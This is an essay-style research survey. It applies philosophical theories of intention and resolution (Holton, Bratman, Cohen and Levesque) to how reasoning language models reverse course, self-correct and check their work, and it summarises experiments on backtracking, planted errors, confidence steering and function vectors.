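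### Resolutions and weakness of will

In *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009), the philosopher Richard Holton examined resolutions, his term for intentions that people form because they expect to be tempted later. For example, someone who decides to stop smoking on Monday knows that she will want a cigarette that day. Carl Ginet explains in his review of the book that a resolution combines an intention to do something with a second intention not to abandon the first because of the expected temptation. For Holton, people show weakness of will when they unreasonably revise a resolution in response to the desires it was meant to defeat.

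Dropping an ordinary intention too easily is a milder fault than weakness of will. In Holton's *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, a person who gives up a plan to eat at one restaurant because she now prefers another is merely fickle. Breaking a resolution is not always weak either. Someone who resolves to go without water for two days, just to see what it feels like, and becomes desperately thirsty after one would be stubborn to carry on.

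A model that writes "I'll check all six cases, even if the pattern looks obvious" has written something in the form of a resolution. If it stops after three because the pattern looks obvious, it has given in to the reason the resolution ruled out. But it has a good reason to stop early if the fourth case turns out to cover the last two.

Holton distinguishes reconsidering a resolution from revising it. A resolution gives a person reason not to reconsider when the temptation she expected arises. If she does reconsider, the resolution is only one consideration among many, and the others may outweigh it. So a model's firmness might show more in how rarely it reconsiders whether to check the remaining cases than in what it decides when it does.

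Holton and Bratman disagree about Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A billionaire offers you a fortune if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the next afternoon that will make you ill for a day. The money arrives in the morning, before you have to drink anything. Bratman thinks that by the afternoon you should obviously reconsider and not drink. Holton agrees that you should decide against drinking if you reconsider, but finds it harder to say whether you should reconsider. Ginet suggests that the case differs from giving up smoking because the smoker expects temptation to distort her judgment, whereas you expect your judgment in the afternoon to be correct.

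*Willing, Wanting, Waiting* also faces the objection, set out in *Reconsidering Resolutions* (2016), that the second intention is as vulnerable to temptation as the first. If so, adding "and I won't change my mind" to a plan would do little to protect it.

### Persistent goals

Computer scientists turned some of these ideas into logic. Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is choice with commitment*, defined commitment by the conditions under which an agent may drop a goal. Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, restate their definition of a persistent goal, which, for an agent x and an outcome p, is

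$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{P-GOAL}(x,p)\equiv{}&\text{GOAL}(x,\text{LATER}\,p)\wedge\text{BEL}(x,\neg p)\\
&\wedge\text{BEFORE}\big(\text{BEL}(x,p)\vee\text{BEL}(x,\Box\neg p),\ \neg\text{GOAL}(x,\text{LATER}\,p)\big).
\end{aligned}
$$

In words, x has the goal that p will be true later and believes that p is not true now. Before x drops the goal, x must come to believe either that p is true or that p will never be true. (BEL stands for belief, and □¬p means that p is false from now on.)

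This is too rigid for most human intentions. Suppose the traveller intends to fly home on Sunday to be with her family, and then learns that they are all coming to her hotel instead. She hasn't flown yet, and she still could, so the definition requires her to keep the goal. Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, describe an agent like this as "fanatically" committed. Their definition adds a reason q for keeping the goal, which gives the agent a third way out:

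$$\text{BEL}(x,p)\;\vee\;\text{BEL}(x,\Box\neg p)\;\vee\;\text{BEL}(x,\neg q).$$

If q is "my family will be at home on Sunday", the traveller can now cancel her flight. The reason can also be a larger goal. A model might be committed to an induction proof only while its goal is to prove the theorem, and could then stop if it found the theorem was false.

The stability this leaves depends on q. In the odd-numbers proof, the model abandons induction before it has finished any other proof, so the theorem still needs proving. The definition would permit this change only if q were something like "I see no shorter proof". If q is as broad as "nothing else looks better", the agent may drop the goal whenever its reasons favor another option, and its commitment barely differs from Davidson's interim report. Levesque and colleagues mention a better alternative, in which goals have priorities that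 change over time and the agent may drop a goal only for a more important one.

The definition also puts no limit on how often the agent reconsiders. Even the traveller who decides afresh each morning which day to fly could satisfy it, provided she always chooses the same day.

Creel and colleagues discuss another problem, which the computer scientist Munindar Singh had pointed out. In the original theory, intending an action means having a persistent goal to have just done it knowingly. An agent can have such a goal only while believing that it hasn't yet been achieved, so nobody could intentionally do the same thing twice in a row. Creel and colleagues solve this by tying each action to an expected outcome. A lumberjack intends each stroke of the axe to make the cut deeper, so no two strokes have quite the same aim. In their version, if an agent notices that an attempt has failed but still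 believes that success is possible, it remains committed and is disposed to try again.

### Correcting a slip

Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) describes a man who goes shopping with a list. If the list says butter and he comes home with margarine, he has made a mistake in performance, which he can't correct by changing the list. If a detective following him writes down "butter", the mistake is in the detective's record. The shopper's purchase is a mistake only because he was supposed to buy butter. If he goes back to exchange the margarine, that is evidence that he still intends to buy butter.

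The psychologist Willem Levelt studied corrections of this kind in speech. In the recordings he used, 53 people described patterns of coloured dots joined by lines and corrected themselves about once in every three descriptions (Levelt, 1984). Levelt analysed the resulting 959 self-repairs in *Monitoring and self-repair in speech* (1983). Typically the speaker notices trouble and breaks off, hesitates or uses an editing term such as "er" or "I mean", and then makes the correction. Speakers usually stopped soon after noticing the trouble, but tended to finish the word they were saying if it was correct.

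*Theories of monitoring and the timing of repairs in spontaneous speech* examined 1,525 repairs by 61 callers to a radio talk show. Many corrections followed the interruption faster than any existing model predicted, including Levelt's. Speakers can evidently plan a correction while they are still talking. So a speaker may begin to change course before she breaks off, and a model may likewise begin to change course before it writes "Wait".

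Van Wijk and Kempen (1987) describe Levelt's distinction between error repairs and appropriateness repairs. "Left, I mean right" corrects an error, while "the dot, the blue dot" replaces a description that was true but not specific enough. In the second case, the speaker may have meant the blue dot all along or may have only just decided to mention its colour, so the repair is weaker evidence than an error repair that the speaker's intention about what to say stayed the same.

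Even an error repair may not depend on an earlier intention. A speaker who can still see the pattern may notice from the dots that "left" is wrong, without remembering what she had meant to say. Similarly, a model that writes that (n + 1)² is n² + 2n + 2 and then corrects the last term to 1 may just have redone the algebra. A return to an earlier method would be better evidence of an intention. Suppose the model drifted into adding differences, wrote "but this was meant to be an induction proof", and went back to induction. Arithmetic alone could not explain the return, because both methods are valid. The model might still have taken the method from the word "induction" in its text, but it would then be using that word as the shopper uses his list, as a guide to what to do.

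A change of means can also be evidence that an intention persisted. Bratman points out that someone who intends to hit a target will normally change how she aims when she learns the target is somewhere else. Bridewell describes a model of intention in which a person who fails to pick up a pen may try a different grip, choose another pen, or form a new plan, each of which gives up more of the original plan than the one before. Similarly, dropping induction is compatible with a lasting intention to prove the theorem.

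### An objection from reinforcement learning

*Plans, Planning, and Intention*, a 2026 conference abstract, challenges Bratman's claims that forming an intention ends deliberation before planning begins and that it makes people switch from thinking about ends to thinking about means. The objection is based on reinforcement learning, a theory of how agents learn from the outcomes of their choices. In the "model-based" version, an agent learns how likely each action is to lead to each situation. It can then simulate a series of actions and estimate how good the outcome would be.

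The abstract equates planning with this kind of simulation. To decide whether to fly on Sunday, the traveller would imagine reaching the airport, catching the plane and getting home, and estimate how likely each step was to succeed. She would therefore compare cabs and buses before deciding to fly. On this account, planning is a form of deliberation, so an intention forms during planning at the earliest, and the agent selects means and ends together. The evidence comes from tasks in which a first choice affects which options people are likely to have later. Their first choices depend on the later rewards and the chance of reaching them, as one would expect if they simulated the whole sequence.

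The best reply is that the claims about stability concern what people do after they decide, and this evidence is about how they reach the decision. Bratman can accept that the traveller thinks about cabs before choosing her flight. Her intention settles which day she flies and leaves other questions open. If the bus is cancelled on Sunday, she can look for a cab without comparing Sunday and Monday again. To test this, researchers have to give people new information after they have chosen.

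*The adaptive value of stubborn goals* (Holton, Niv and O'Reilly, 2025) reviews experiments on how people stick to goals. In one, adults and children who had chosen between two goals tended to keep their choice when they later learned the costs, even though they had not invested anything in it. In another, people increasingly ignored information about alternative goals as they progressed, but still responded when their own goal lost value. According to the review, people are also often flexible about how they reach a goal while holding rigidly to the goal itself. For example, someone who can't find lasagne sheets may drive to another shop instead of cooking something else.

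A defender of the abstract could add a bonus for the current goal to the simulation, and the simulated agent would then persist too. The two sides would still disagree about whether people keep evaluating and rejecting the alternatives or largely stop evaluating them. In the experiment on progress towards a goal, the more committed participants were worse at reporting what they had seen of the alternatives, which suggests that they had partly stopped evaluating them. One could test for the same thing in a model midway through an induction proof by checking whether its activations still represent how well other methods would work.

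### Five explanations for one change of course

The odd-numbers proof switches from induction to differences at "Wait", and at least five explanations fit that text.

- **Self-repair:** The model intended to use differences from the beginning. "Induction" was an unlikely draw by the sampling routine, and "Wait" brings the text back into line with the intention.
- **Reasoned revision:** The model intended to use induction, noticed that 2k − 1 equals k² − (k − 1)², and changed its plan because this gave a shorter proof.
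- **Irresolution:** The model intended to use induction but reopened the question without a good reason, and might easily have reopened it again.
- **Forgetting:** The intention to use induction stopped affecting what the model wrote, without the model reconsidering it. The word "induction" was still in the context, but later computation no longer drew on it.
- **Switching by chance:** The model strongly favoured continuing with induction, but the sampling routine happened to draw "Wait", and the model then continued from the new text.

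Three experiments could help tell them apart. Researchers could resample the response from just before the model names a method and from just before "Wait". They could plant a small algebraic error in the induction step. They could also remove the reason for the change by deleting the identity for 2k − 1 whenever the model writes it and letting the model continue from there.

| Explanation | Resampling | Planting an error | Removing the identity |
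|---|---|---|---|
| Self-repair | Before the method is named, most runs choose differences | The model leaves induction whether or not it fixes the error | The model keeps trying to bring the identity back |
| Reasoned revision | Most runs choose induction, and those that find the identity tend to switch | The model fixes the error and continues with induction until it finds the identity | The model finishes the induction |
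| Irresolution | Runs leave induction at many points and for various methods | The model often gives up on induction, though the error is easy to fix | The model still often leaves induction |
| Forgetting | Runs leave induction more often as the announcement recedes | The model may fix the algebra but lose track of the method | Little changes, but a reminder of the method helps |
| Chance | Nearly all runs from just before "Wait" finish the induction | The model fixes the error and continues | Switches remain about as rare as before |

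In a hypothetical example, researchers resample from before the method is named, and the model chooses induction in 90 of 100 runs, which counts against self-repair. They then restart the response 100 times from just before "Wait". The model writes the identity in 30 runs and abandons induction in 27 of them. It also abandons induction in 7 of the other 70, for a total of 34. When the researchers delete the identity each time, only 12 runs abandon induction. The identity therefore accounts for about 22 of the 34 changes, and reasoned revision is the best explanation for those.

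Next, the researchers plant the error while still deleting the identity. The model fixes the error and finishes the induction in 82 runs, overlooks it and finishes in 4, and leaves induction in 14. Without the error, it left induction in 12 runs, hardly fewer, so an obstacle that the model can overcome doesn't make it give up the plan. When the researchers remove the error and add a reminder that the proof is by induction, the model still leaves induction in 11 runs, so there is little sign that it had been forgetting the plan.

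The 12 changes that don't depend on the identity could be due to chance or irresolution, which differ in degree. If the rest of the induction takes six sentences, a model with a 2% chance of leaving it at each sentence would do so in about 11 of 100 runs, so it is mostly keeping to its plan. At 30% per sentence, it would leave in about 88 runs, so it has hardly settled on the plan. But over 100 sentences, even a 2% chance per sentence would produce at least one departure in 87% of runs. A single unexplained change in a long chain of thought is therefore weak evidence that the model was irresolute.

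These experiments don't distinguish an intention to use induction from a continually updated judgment that induction looks best, because a model with either would switch when it found a much shorter proof. Researchers could instead offer a method only slightly better than induction. Suppose, in another hypothetical example, that the model chooses this method in 70% of fresh attempts but switches to it in only 10% when already halfway through the induction. Part of that gap would be reasonable under either explanation, since finishing a proof takes less work than starting another. If the gap remained when both methods needed the same amount of further writing, the model would be showing something like the resistance to reconsideration that Bratman describes. However, a general tendency to continue whatever text it is given could also produce the gap.

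## Reversals and self-corrections in reasoning models

The "Wait" in the odd-numbers proof is typical of reasoning models, whose chains of thought contain many passages that begin with "wait", "let me check" or "alternatively". In some of these passages the model abandons a method or an answer, and in others it only seems about to. Since 2025, researchers have counted these passages, triggered and suppressed them, and tested whether models flag planted errors. Some of the results help show whether a model was repairing a slip, revising for a reason or switching by chance.

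### The "aha moment"

The best-known example comes from *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes how the company DeepSeek trained its reasoning models. An early one, R1-Zero, learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone. It wrote 16 responses to each question, and a program rewarded those that gave the right final answer in the right format, regardless of the reasoning. Partway through training, while solving an equation with nested square roots, the model squared both sides twice, reached a fourth-degree equation, and wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then wrote that it would re-evaluate the problem step by step.

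The published example shows the model reconsidering its solution but not revising it, although DeepSeek presented this as a model learning to rethink. After the announcement, the model returns to the original equation, squares both sides and proposes to square them again, as it did the first time. The example ends there, before any change of method or answer.

The word counts are better evidence of a change. During training, words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. Responses also grew much longer, and DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length at about step 8,200, so longer responses may explain part of the increase.

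Some of this behaviour probably existed before reinforcement learning. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) cites one study that found self-reflection before this training began, and another in which a model learned to correct itself without adopting R1-Zero's human-sounding tone. After peer review, DeepSeek revised its paper to describe its model in less human terms, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

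The example attracted attention partly because earlier models had been bad at correcting themselves. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) summarizes studies from 2024 which found that models could not reliably correct their reasoning without outside feedback, and that trying sometimes made it worse. One survey found no convincing cases of successful self-correction using feedback from prompted models, except on tasks unusually well suited to it.

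### Many checks, one answer

Most "wait" passages leave the answer unchanged. In *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) studied about 3,000 responses from each of three open models with 32 billion parameters: Olmo 3, Qwen 3 and a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained on R1's responses). They looked for answer proposals, which are sentences that state an answer at a point where the model could plausibly stop reasoning almost at once. "Therefore, I think the answer is 400" is a proposal, but "Maybe the answer is 400" and "Let me make sure 400 is correct" are not. A language model identified the proposals, and about 89% of its picks agreed with the researchers' labels.

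In 84–89% of responses, the model proposed only one answer, but it proposed that answer five to nine times on average. A word like "Wait", "But" or "Hmm" immediately followed at least half of the earlier proposals but only about 2% of the final ones. Cheng and colleagues call this backtracking, although in most responses the model kept the answer it rechecked. Counting every "Wait" as a reversal would therefore greatly overstate how often these models change their answers.

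Cheng and colleagues suspected that a model stops checking once it is confident enough. After each proposal, they inserted "My confidence in this answer, on a scale from 0 to 9, is" and calculated the average number the model would give. This average only weakly predicted whether the model would stop. They then averaged the activations at the end of the inserted sentence for 100 proposals with high stated confidence and for 100 with low, and used the difference between the two averages as a steering direction.

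How far the activations lay along this direction predicted stopping better than the stated number did in Olmo (correlations of 0.49 versus 0.33) and Qwen (0.64 versus 0.26), but didn't predict it at all in the distilled model.

In all three models, adding the confidence direction at the last token of a proposal lowered the probability of a word like "Wait" by 0.22 to 0.34, and subtracting it raised the probability by 0.36 to 0.42. When the researchers kept steering from a proposal in the middle of a response, adding the direction removed about four later proposals and 1,300 tokens on average, with little loss of accuracy. Subtracting it added nearly five proposals and 2,500 tokens. Inserting a sentence that confidently restated the answer made the models finish soon afterwards more often than steering at a single token did.

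In one example, Olmo reaches 107, the correct answer to a competition problem, and then writes that the answer may be smaller because this is an Olympiad problem, a doubt unrelated to its calculation. When the researchers steer it toward confidence, it writes "So I'll go with 107" and stops. But other doubts were useful. Steering from the first token lowered Olmo's accuracy on competition problems from 80.8% to 75.8%, and waiting 5,000 tokens before steering avoided most of that loss.

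These experiments show that changing a model's confidence can change the amount of checking it does, but not that confidence normally determines that amount. Models sometimes stop without sounding confident, writing that they have spent long enough and will go with what they have. Stopping then looks more like a practical decision than a conclusion about the facts.

### Reversals before any word

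A model can also reverse without writing anything. Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, studied Huginn-0125, a model with 3.5 billion parameters that passes its activations through the same four layers many times before it produces a token. In training, the number of rounds varied, so the model's last layers can turn the activations after any round into an answer. With P for the first layers, R for the repeated ones and C for the last ones, the model processes a question x as

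$$h_0=P(x),\qquad h_i=R(h_{i-1}),\qquad p_i=\operatorname{softmax}(C(h_i)),$$

where p_i gives the probabilities of its possible answers if it stopped after round i.

Cui and Ye ran the model for 30 rounds on 260 four-option questions. When asked how starfish are classified, the model first spread its probability across the options, then favoured "fish", and finally moved to the correct answer, "echinoderm". They counted a reversal when one option led for at least three rounds in a row and a different option later did the same and became the final answer. This happened in 32% of cases.

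In 72% of the reversals, the model abandoned the wrong option closest in meaning to the question, in 22% the next closest, and in 6% the least close. Since these figures add up to 100%, either the model never abandoned a correct answer or the table leaves those cases out. The new answer was correct in 52% of reversals, whereas a model that left a wrong answer and picked at random from the other three would be correct a third of the time.

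Accuracy was 34% higher in cases with a reversal than in those without, and Cui and Ye conclude that revising makes the model more accurate. But the model may have reversed on questions it was more likely to get right anyway.

The most likely explanation for these reversals is that a quick association with the question gives way to an answer the model takes longer to work out. Random sampling can't cause them, and neither can a habit of writing "Wait", because the model samples no tokens between rounds. Cui and Ye call the early stage "shallow commitment", but ranking "fish" first for three rounds doesn't show that the model resisted reconsidering it or had ruled out "echinoderm". The experiment shows a tentative answer being overtaken, which can happen while the model is still undecided.

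### Errors planted in the reasoning

Researchers can give a model a known reason to correct itself by planting an error in its reasoning. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 into the reasoning of four models and let them continue. Qwen3-4B openly corrected the error in 43% of cases on school mathematics and 82% on harder problems. The other three models, all distilled from R1, did so in under 6% of cases on the school problems. Yet in 55–78% of cases they gave the right final answer after reasoning that still contained the error. In one response, the reasoning concludes that the answer is $20, but the reply correctly gives $18.

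Phan and colleagues call this hidden self-correction. To test whether the models were ignoring the reasoning and solving the problem again in the reply, they hid the question so that the models had to rely on the faulty reasoning, and the pattern persisted. But if the reasoning restates the figures from the problem, a model can still use them to redo the calculation.

On either account, the model still solved the problem it had been given, so these cases are good candidates for self-repair. They are weaker evidence that the model remembered what it had been about to write, because it can usually find the right answer by looking at the problem again, just as the speaker can look again at the coloured dots.

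Models recover from their own mistakes much less often than from planted ones. When the same four models reached a wrong conclusion without any planted error, they still gave the right answer in at most about one case in nine. This isn't surprising, since a planted error is one the model would seldom make, on a problem it can often solve, while its own mistakes have already got past any checks it made. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports finding no silent corrections in ordinary reasoning, except where the model had probably seen the question in training.

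Models can correct planted errors without special training for it. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025), every model corrected some planted errors, including models whose developers had not advertised such training, though all except R1 lost accuracy. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025), a wrong first step lowered the accuracy of every model except the largest Qwen3, which did equally well with or without it.

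Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested whether it matters whose error it seems to be. Asked for 1 + 1, a model finds "The answer is 3" either in the user's message or in its own reply. Tsui defines the model's blind spot as

$$\text{blind spot}=1-\frac{P(\text{correct}\mid\text{error in its own reply})}{P(\text{correct}\mid\text{error in the user's message})}.$$

A model's blind spot is the relative drop in how often it reaches the right answer when an error is in its own reply instead of the user's message. For example, a drop from 80% to 20% is a blind spot of 75%. The average blind spot was 64.5% across 14 models without reasoning training. Reasoning models had a small blind spot or did slightly better with errors in their own replies.

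The blind spot is hard to explain as commitment to an answer already given, because the models hadn't chosen the answer and could tell it was wrong when it came from someone else. When Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error, the blind spot shrank by 89% on average. This is almost the opposite of the stability Bratman describes, since the models kept an answer despite a decisive reason to drop it, then dropped it after a word that gave no reason.

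The position of the error may matter more than its apparent author. A reply that reads "The answer is 3." looks finished, so the model may end its turn, whereas a user's message calls for a response. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of position from that of apparent authorship. The blind spot is also hard to measure for mistakes that models make naturally. When Tsui presented models' own uncorrected errors to them as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3–10.8%, and they may have lacked the ability to catch the rest.

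### Changing course for a reason or by chance

*On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) describes a response that looks like a reasoned revision. The researchers gave Vision-R1, a model that works with images, a false line of reasoning in which a boat was far from some potted plants. The model first accepted this, then identified an inconsistency and concluded that the boat and the plants were next to each other, suggesting that the earlier reasoning was mistaken. But models in the same tests sometimes rejected a false claim by appealing to general knowledge, for example that kites usually fly high, rather than to the picture, so a plausible reason for a revision may not come from the relevant evidence.

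d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked for changes of strategy in more than a million responses to mathematics problems, cryptic crossword clues and sliding-block puzzles. Most came from a small model with 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-4o judged whether a response dropped one strategy for another, which is a stricter test than looking for the word "wait". It found such a change in only 6.3% of responses. In the small model, responses with a change were correct 2.6% of the time, compared with 16.4% of the others.

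That comparison is misleading because more than four fifths of the changes occurred in the sliding-block puzzles, which the small model almost never solved, with or without a change. In mathematics, responses with a change were correct less often than the others (14% versus 33%). In crosswords they were correct more often (20% versus 10%), but when d'Aliberti and Ribeiro compared responses to the same clue, the difference could have been due to chance.

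Even when two responses answer the same problem, the model has more reason to change strategy in the one that has gone wrong, so changes could be more common in wrong responses without causing the errors. d'Aliberti and Ribeiro conclude that the changes are symptoms of unstable inference rather than a mechanism for self-correction. Their data fit that view, but they would also fit a model that changes strategy for good reasons but usually too late. Resampling from just before each change would help distinguish these explanations.

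They also tested reconsideration prompted by someone else, running each problem a second time with an added line that began "Wait, we need to reconsider." In mathematics this raised the small model's accuracy from 32% to 41%. It turned 50,574 wrong answers into right ones and 23,500 right answers into wrong ones. Because the model had begun with about twice as many wrong answers as right ones, these changes amounted to 23% of each group. The model may also have swapped many wrong answers for other wrong ones, which these counts don't show. Still, there is little sign that its right answers were firmly settled, though some would probably have changed on a second attempt even without the added line.

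Chance can also affect whether a response contains reversals. In *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) varied only the first word of the reasoning in models distilled from R1. After "Okay" or "Alright", the models wrote long responses that checked and revisited earlier steps. After words such as "To", they tended to go straight through to an answer. A reversal late in a response may therefore depend partly on which opening word was sampled.

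The opening word seems to select a way of working, and the model may then change course for good reasons within it, which is different from switching by chance at "Wait". On questions such as 6 + 3 in base 7, where a model has to resist the familiar answer, starting with a word like "Okay" improved results by up to 60%. The models were bad at choosing the way of working for themselves, checking too little on these questions and too much when asked for the capital of a country.

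Nguyen and colleagues trace the problem to the training examples. The distilled models learned from a mix of direct and backtracking solutions, with nothing to explain why a problem got one kind or the other. The researchers reproduced the effect in a simple task where two chains of equations branched from a starting variable and the model had to follow the correct one. The training solutions always took the correct branch without explaining the choice. By the end of training, the model was highly confident at the fork whether it chose correctly or not. A model can therefore give its first step a very high probability without good grounds for choosing it.

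### Checking as a trained habit

Reinforcement learning can also reward checking phrases that do no work. *DeepSeek-R1* gives the formula for how strongly each response counts in training. If r_i is the reward for response i, its advantage is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)},$$

where G is the number of responses to the question. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Suppose 4 of 16 responses are correct and all are in the right format. Each correct response then has an advantage of about 1.73, and each of the others about −0.58. A "Wait" in a correct response shares in its advantage whether it exposed a mistake or interrupted a calculation that was going well.

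Over many questions, training should reinforce a phrase that makes no difference about as often as it discourages it. But a phrase that often leads to useful checks will become more common, and the model may then also write it where there is nothing to check. R1-Zero's reward also ignored length, apart from the maximum. Bratman's argument for leaving settled questions alone depends on deliberation taking time and effort. If reopening a question barely lowers a model's reward, training does little to teach the model to leave it closed.

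DeepSeek wanted R1 to reason in the first person, with reflection and verification, so annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a conversational style, and a language model rewrote more examples to match. When R1 writes that it should double-check something, it does so partly because people selected examples that sounded like this.

Tsui counted phrases such as "Wait", "But" and "Hold on" in collections of training examples. In the usual collections for models without reasoning training, the typical example contained none. In two large collections written by reasoning models, the median numbers per example were 30 and 170. Tsui then trained a version of Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from one of these two collections. The table shows how the blind spot changed in this model and in one that DeepSeek had built on the same base with about 600,000 reasoning examples.

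| Task | Llama-3.1-8B | After 5,306 examples | DeepSeek's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 83% | 9% | 49% |
| School mathematics | 97% | 35% | 13% |
| Harder mathematics | 89% | 21% | 1% |

Over 98% of the 5,306 examples were unrelated to mathematics, yet they helped the model correct mathematical errors. The model therefore learned mostly a general tendency to review its work.

Bratman judges habits of reconsidering by how well they serve an agent in the long run. By that standard, a habit of checking can still serve a model well if real problems trigger it. Phan and colleagues found some evidence that they do. They compared activations from replies that silently corrected a planted error with activations from ordinary correct replies. In R1-32B, the difference translated into words such as "Wait" and "but actually". In Qwen3-4B, adding the difference raised accuracy after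 planted errors from 77% to nearly 90%, and subtracting it lowered accuracy to just over 50%. But added doubt could also lead the model to reject correct solutions.

### From a reversal to an earlier intention

A model that writes "Wait" and abandons induction may still have intended to use it, because intentions can change. A person who learns that her flight is full changes her plans, but that doesn't show that she never had any. Similarly, a committed agent would correct a planted error or leave a method that has failed. Reversals without a reason are better evidence against a commitment. If a model regularly changes an answer just because it is asked to reconsider, it wasn't firmly committed to that answer, though it may have been committed to solving the problem throughout.

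A model can write the words of a revision without revising an intention, so a reversal in its text does not by itself show that it had one. The opposite argument, that a model can only revise an intention it already had, is true only of revision in the strict sense. In the planted-error experiments, a model may write that it made a mistake about a step that someone else inserted. It retracts a claim it never chose to make, in the same words it would use to give up a plan. Huginn-0125 moves from "fish" to "echinoderm" without having announced or acted on either. A model that began with "Okay" may write "Wait" after a correct step because responses of that kind usually contain a "Wait".

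To support the second argument, researchers need evidence of the earlier state that doesn't come from the reversal. For answers, they can get some evidence by interrupting the model before it writes "Wait". If the model gives the same answer each time and has passed its commitment boundary, it had at least a stable answer to revise. None of the experiments on reversals includes an equivalent test for a method such as induction.

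In the odd-numbers proof, researchers could read a probe for the proof method at every token and use steering to check that the model uses what the probe detects. If the probe shows induction while the model sets up notation that only induction needs, then switches to differences once the identity for 2k − 1 appears, that would be good evidence that the model had a plan and revised it for a reason. If the probe already shows differences while the model is still writing the induction step, the model began to change course before it wrote "Wait", as speakers sometimes do before they break off. If the probe shows no method before the word "induction", the sampling routine may have settled the method, and any commitment to it began when the model announced it.

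## Whether these states count as intentions

Iwan Williams, a philosopher at the University of Copenhagen, has asked most directly whether states like the one behind "rabbit" are intentions. In the abstract of the preprint "Intention-like representations in language models?", listed on PhilPeople, Williams argues that models have representations that resemble intentions in many respects but differ from human intentions in important ways. Williams explains the argument at length in *Iwan Williams*, a 2026 interview on the AITEC Philosophy Podcast.

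### Five marks of an intention

Williams collects five features that philosophers associate with intentions, without offering a definition, and checks how far a model's representations share them. One is directive function: an intention functions to change the world to match it, whereas a belief functions to match the world as it is. Someone who intends to put beer in the fridge should go and buy some if the fridge is empty, while someone who believes there is beer in the fridge should drop the belief on finding none.

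People's intentions vary in how far ahead they reach (distality) and how much detail they leave open (abstraction). People can intend to click their fingers now or to retire in thirty years. A dancer may intend an exact sequence of movements, while someone who intends to find a well-paid job leaves open which job, when, and how to get it. A system whose states only concerned the next moment, or only specified exact outputs, would be less like a person in this respect.

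The idea that commitment and planning are marks of intention comes mainly from Bratman. Commitment means that an intention settles a question and keeps it settled, and planning means that the intention shapes later thinking about means and options. The two depend on each other, since an abstract intention needs planning to fill in the details, and there is little point in planning a trip that one hasn't committed to.

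Williams expects some states to have only some of the marks, or to have them only to a degree, and would rather describe such cases than force a yes-or-no answer. That seems sensible, but some marks matter more than others. A desire to live by the sea one day is also directive, distant and abstract. Commitment and planning separate intentions from desires, so a state with only the other three marks would not be most of the way to being an intention.

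### Function vectors and output features

Language models can pick up a task from examples. Given "rich, poor, young, old, big, small, up", a model will usually continue with "down" without being told to look for opposites. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) found in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* that a small number of attention heads carry a compact representation of the task, which they call a function vector. This is the first of Williams's two candidates.

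*Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) sets out how to extract one. For a task t, such as finding opposites, the researchers take N prompts that the model completes correctly and average the output of each attention head h over them. They then shuffle the answers in the examples, so that a prompt no longer demonstrates the task, and replace one head's output with its average. If the right answer becomes more likely, that head carries information about the task. They repeat this for every head, keep the set H of the most effective ones, and add up their averages:

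$$\bar a_h^{\,t}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}a_h(p_i),\qquad v_t=\sum_{h\in H}\bar a_h^{\,t}.$$

The researchers can then add the vector v_t to the activations at the last token of a prompt that contains no examples. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) illustrates this with the prompt "good:", where adding the vector for opposites makes the model answer "bad". Todd and colleagues found that function vectors also work in ordinary prose, and that adding two of them sometimes produces a new, more complex task. Function vectors often contain information about the range of possible answers, but that information alone was not enough to reconstruct them, so they seem to represent something about the operation itself.

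Williams's other candidate is the output feature, which promotes a particular output instead of responding to something in the input. The main example is the "rabbit" feature that Lindsey and colleagues found at the newline in the carrot couplet.

### How the candidates score

Both candidates direct what the model writes, because adding or suppressing them changes it. Whether directing is their function depends on what "function" means. In a loose sense, a part's function is whatever it contributes to the workings of the whole. In a stricter sense, it is the effect for which something selected the part, as animals have hearts today because pumping blood helped their ancestors survive. During pretraining, a model predicts the next token of existing text and writes nothing of its own, so training may have selected these states because they improve predictions, with their effect on the model's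 own writing as a by-product. Williams concludes that some models may have directive representations in the strict sense and others only in the loose one. Models trained by reinforcement learning more plausibly have them in the strict sense, because that training rewards responses the model itself wrote.

A model reads the whole prompt before it writes anything, so a function vector or output feature that is active partway through the prompt isn't yet directing any output. It may be closer to a description of what the model has read than to an intention. This problem mostly doesn't apply to the couplet, because the activations at the newline produced the first word of the second line.

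Williams thinks the case for distality and abstraction is fairly strong. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, summarize the preprint as finding representations that concern content at least ten tokens away. But *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) gives a reason for caution about function vectors: those that worked when transplanted tended to appear only at the colon before an answer, where the model was about to use them. What researchers can extract looks more like an instruction assembled at the moment of use than one stored in advance, although the model may hold information about the task elsewhere in a form that doesn't transplant well.

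The evidence for planning comes mostly from the couplet, since the research on function vectors didn't examine how one representation constrains another. Williams compares the required rhyme to an end, and the words it activates, "rabbit" and "habit", to suitable means. The comparison is fair but limited. A traveller who needs to reach the airport and thinks of both the cab and the bus is still deliberating about means, and the couplet doesn't clearly show the model getting beyond that stage.

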